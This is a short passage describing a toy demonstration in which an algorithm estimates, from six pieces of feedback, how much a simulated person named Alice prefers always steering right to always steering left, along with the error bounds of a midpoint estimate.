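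In a small demonstration, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and an algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any answer from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have led to an error of up to 1.64. The algorithm's actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes 0, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers.
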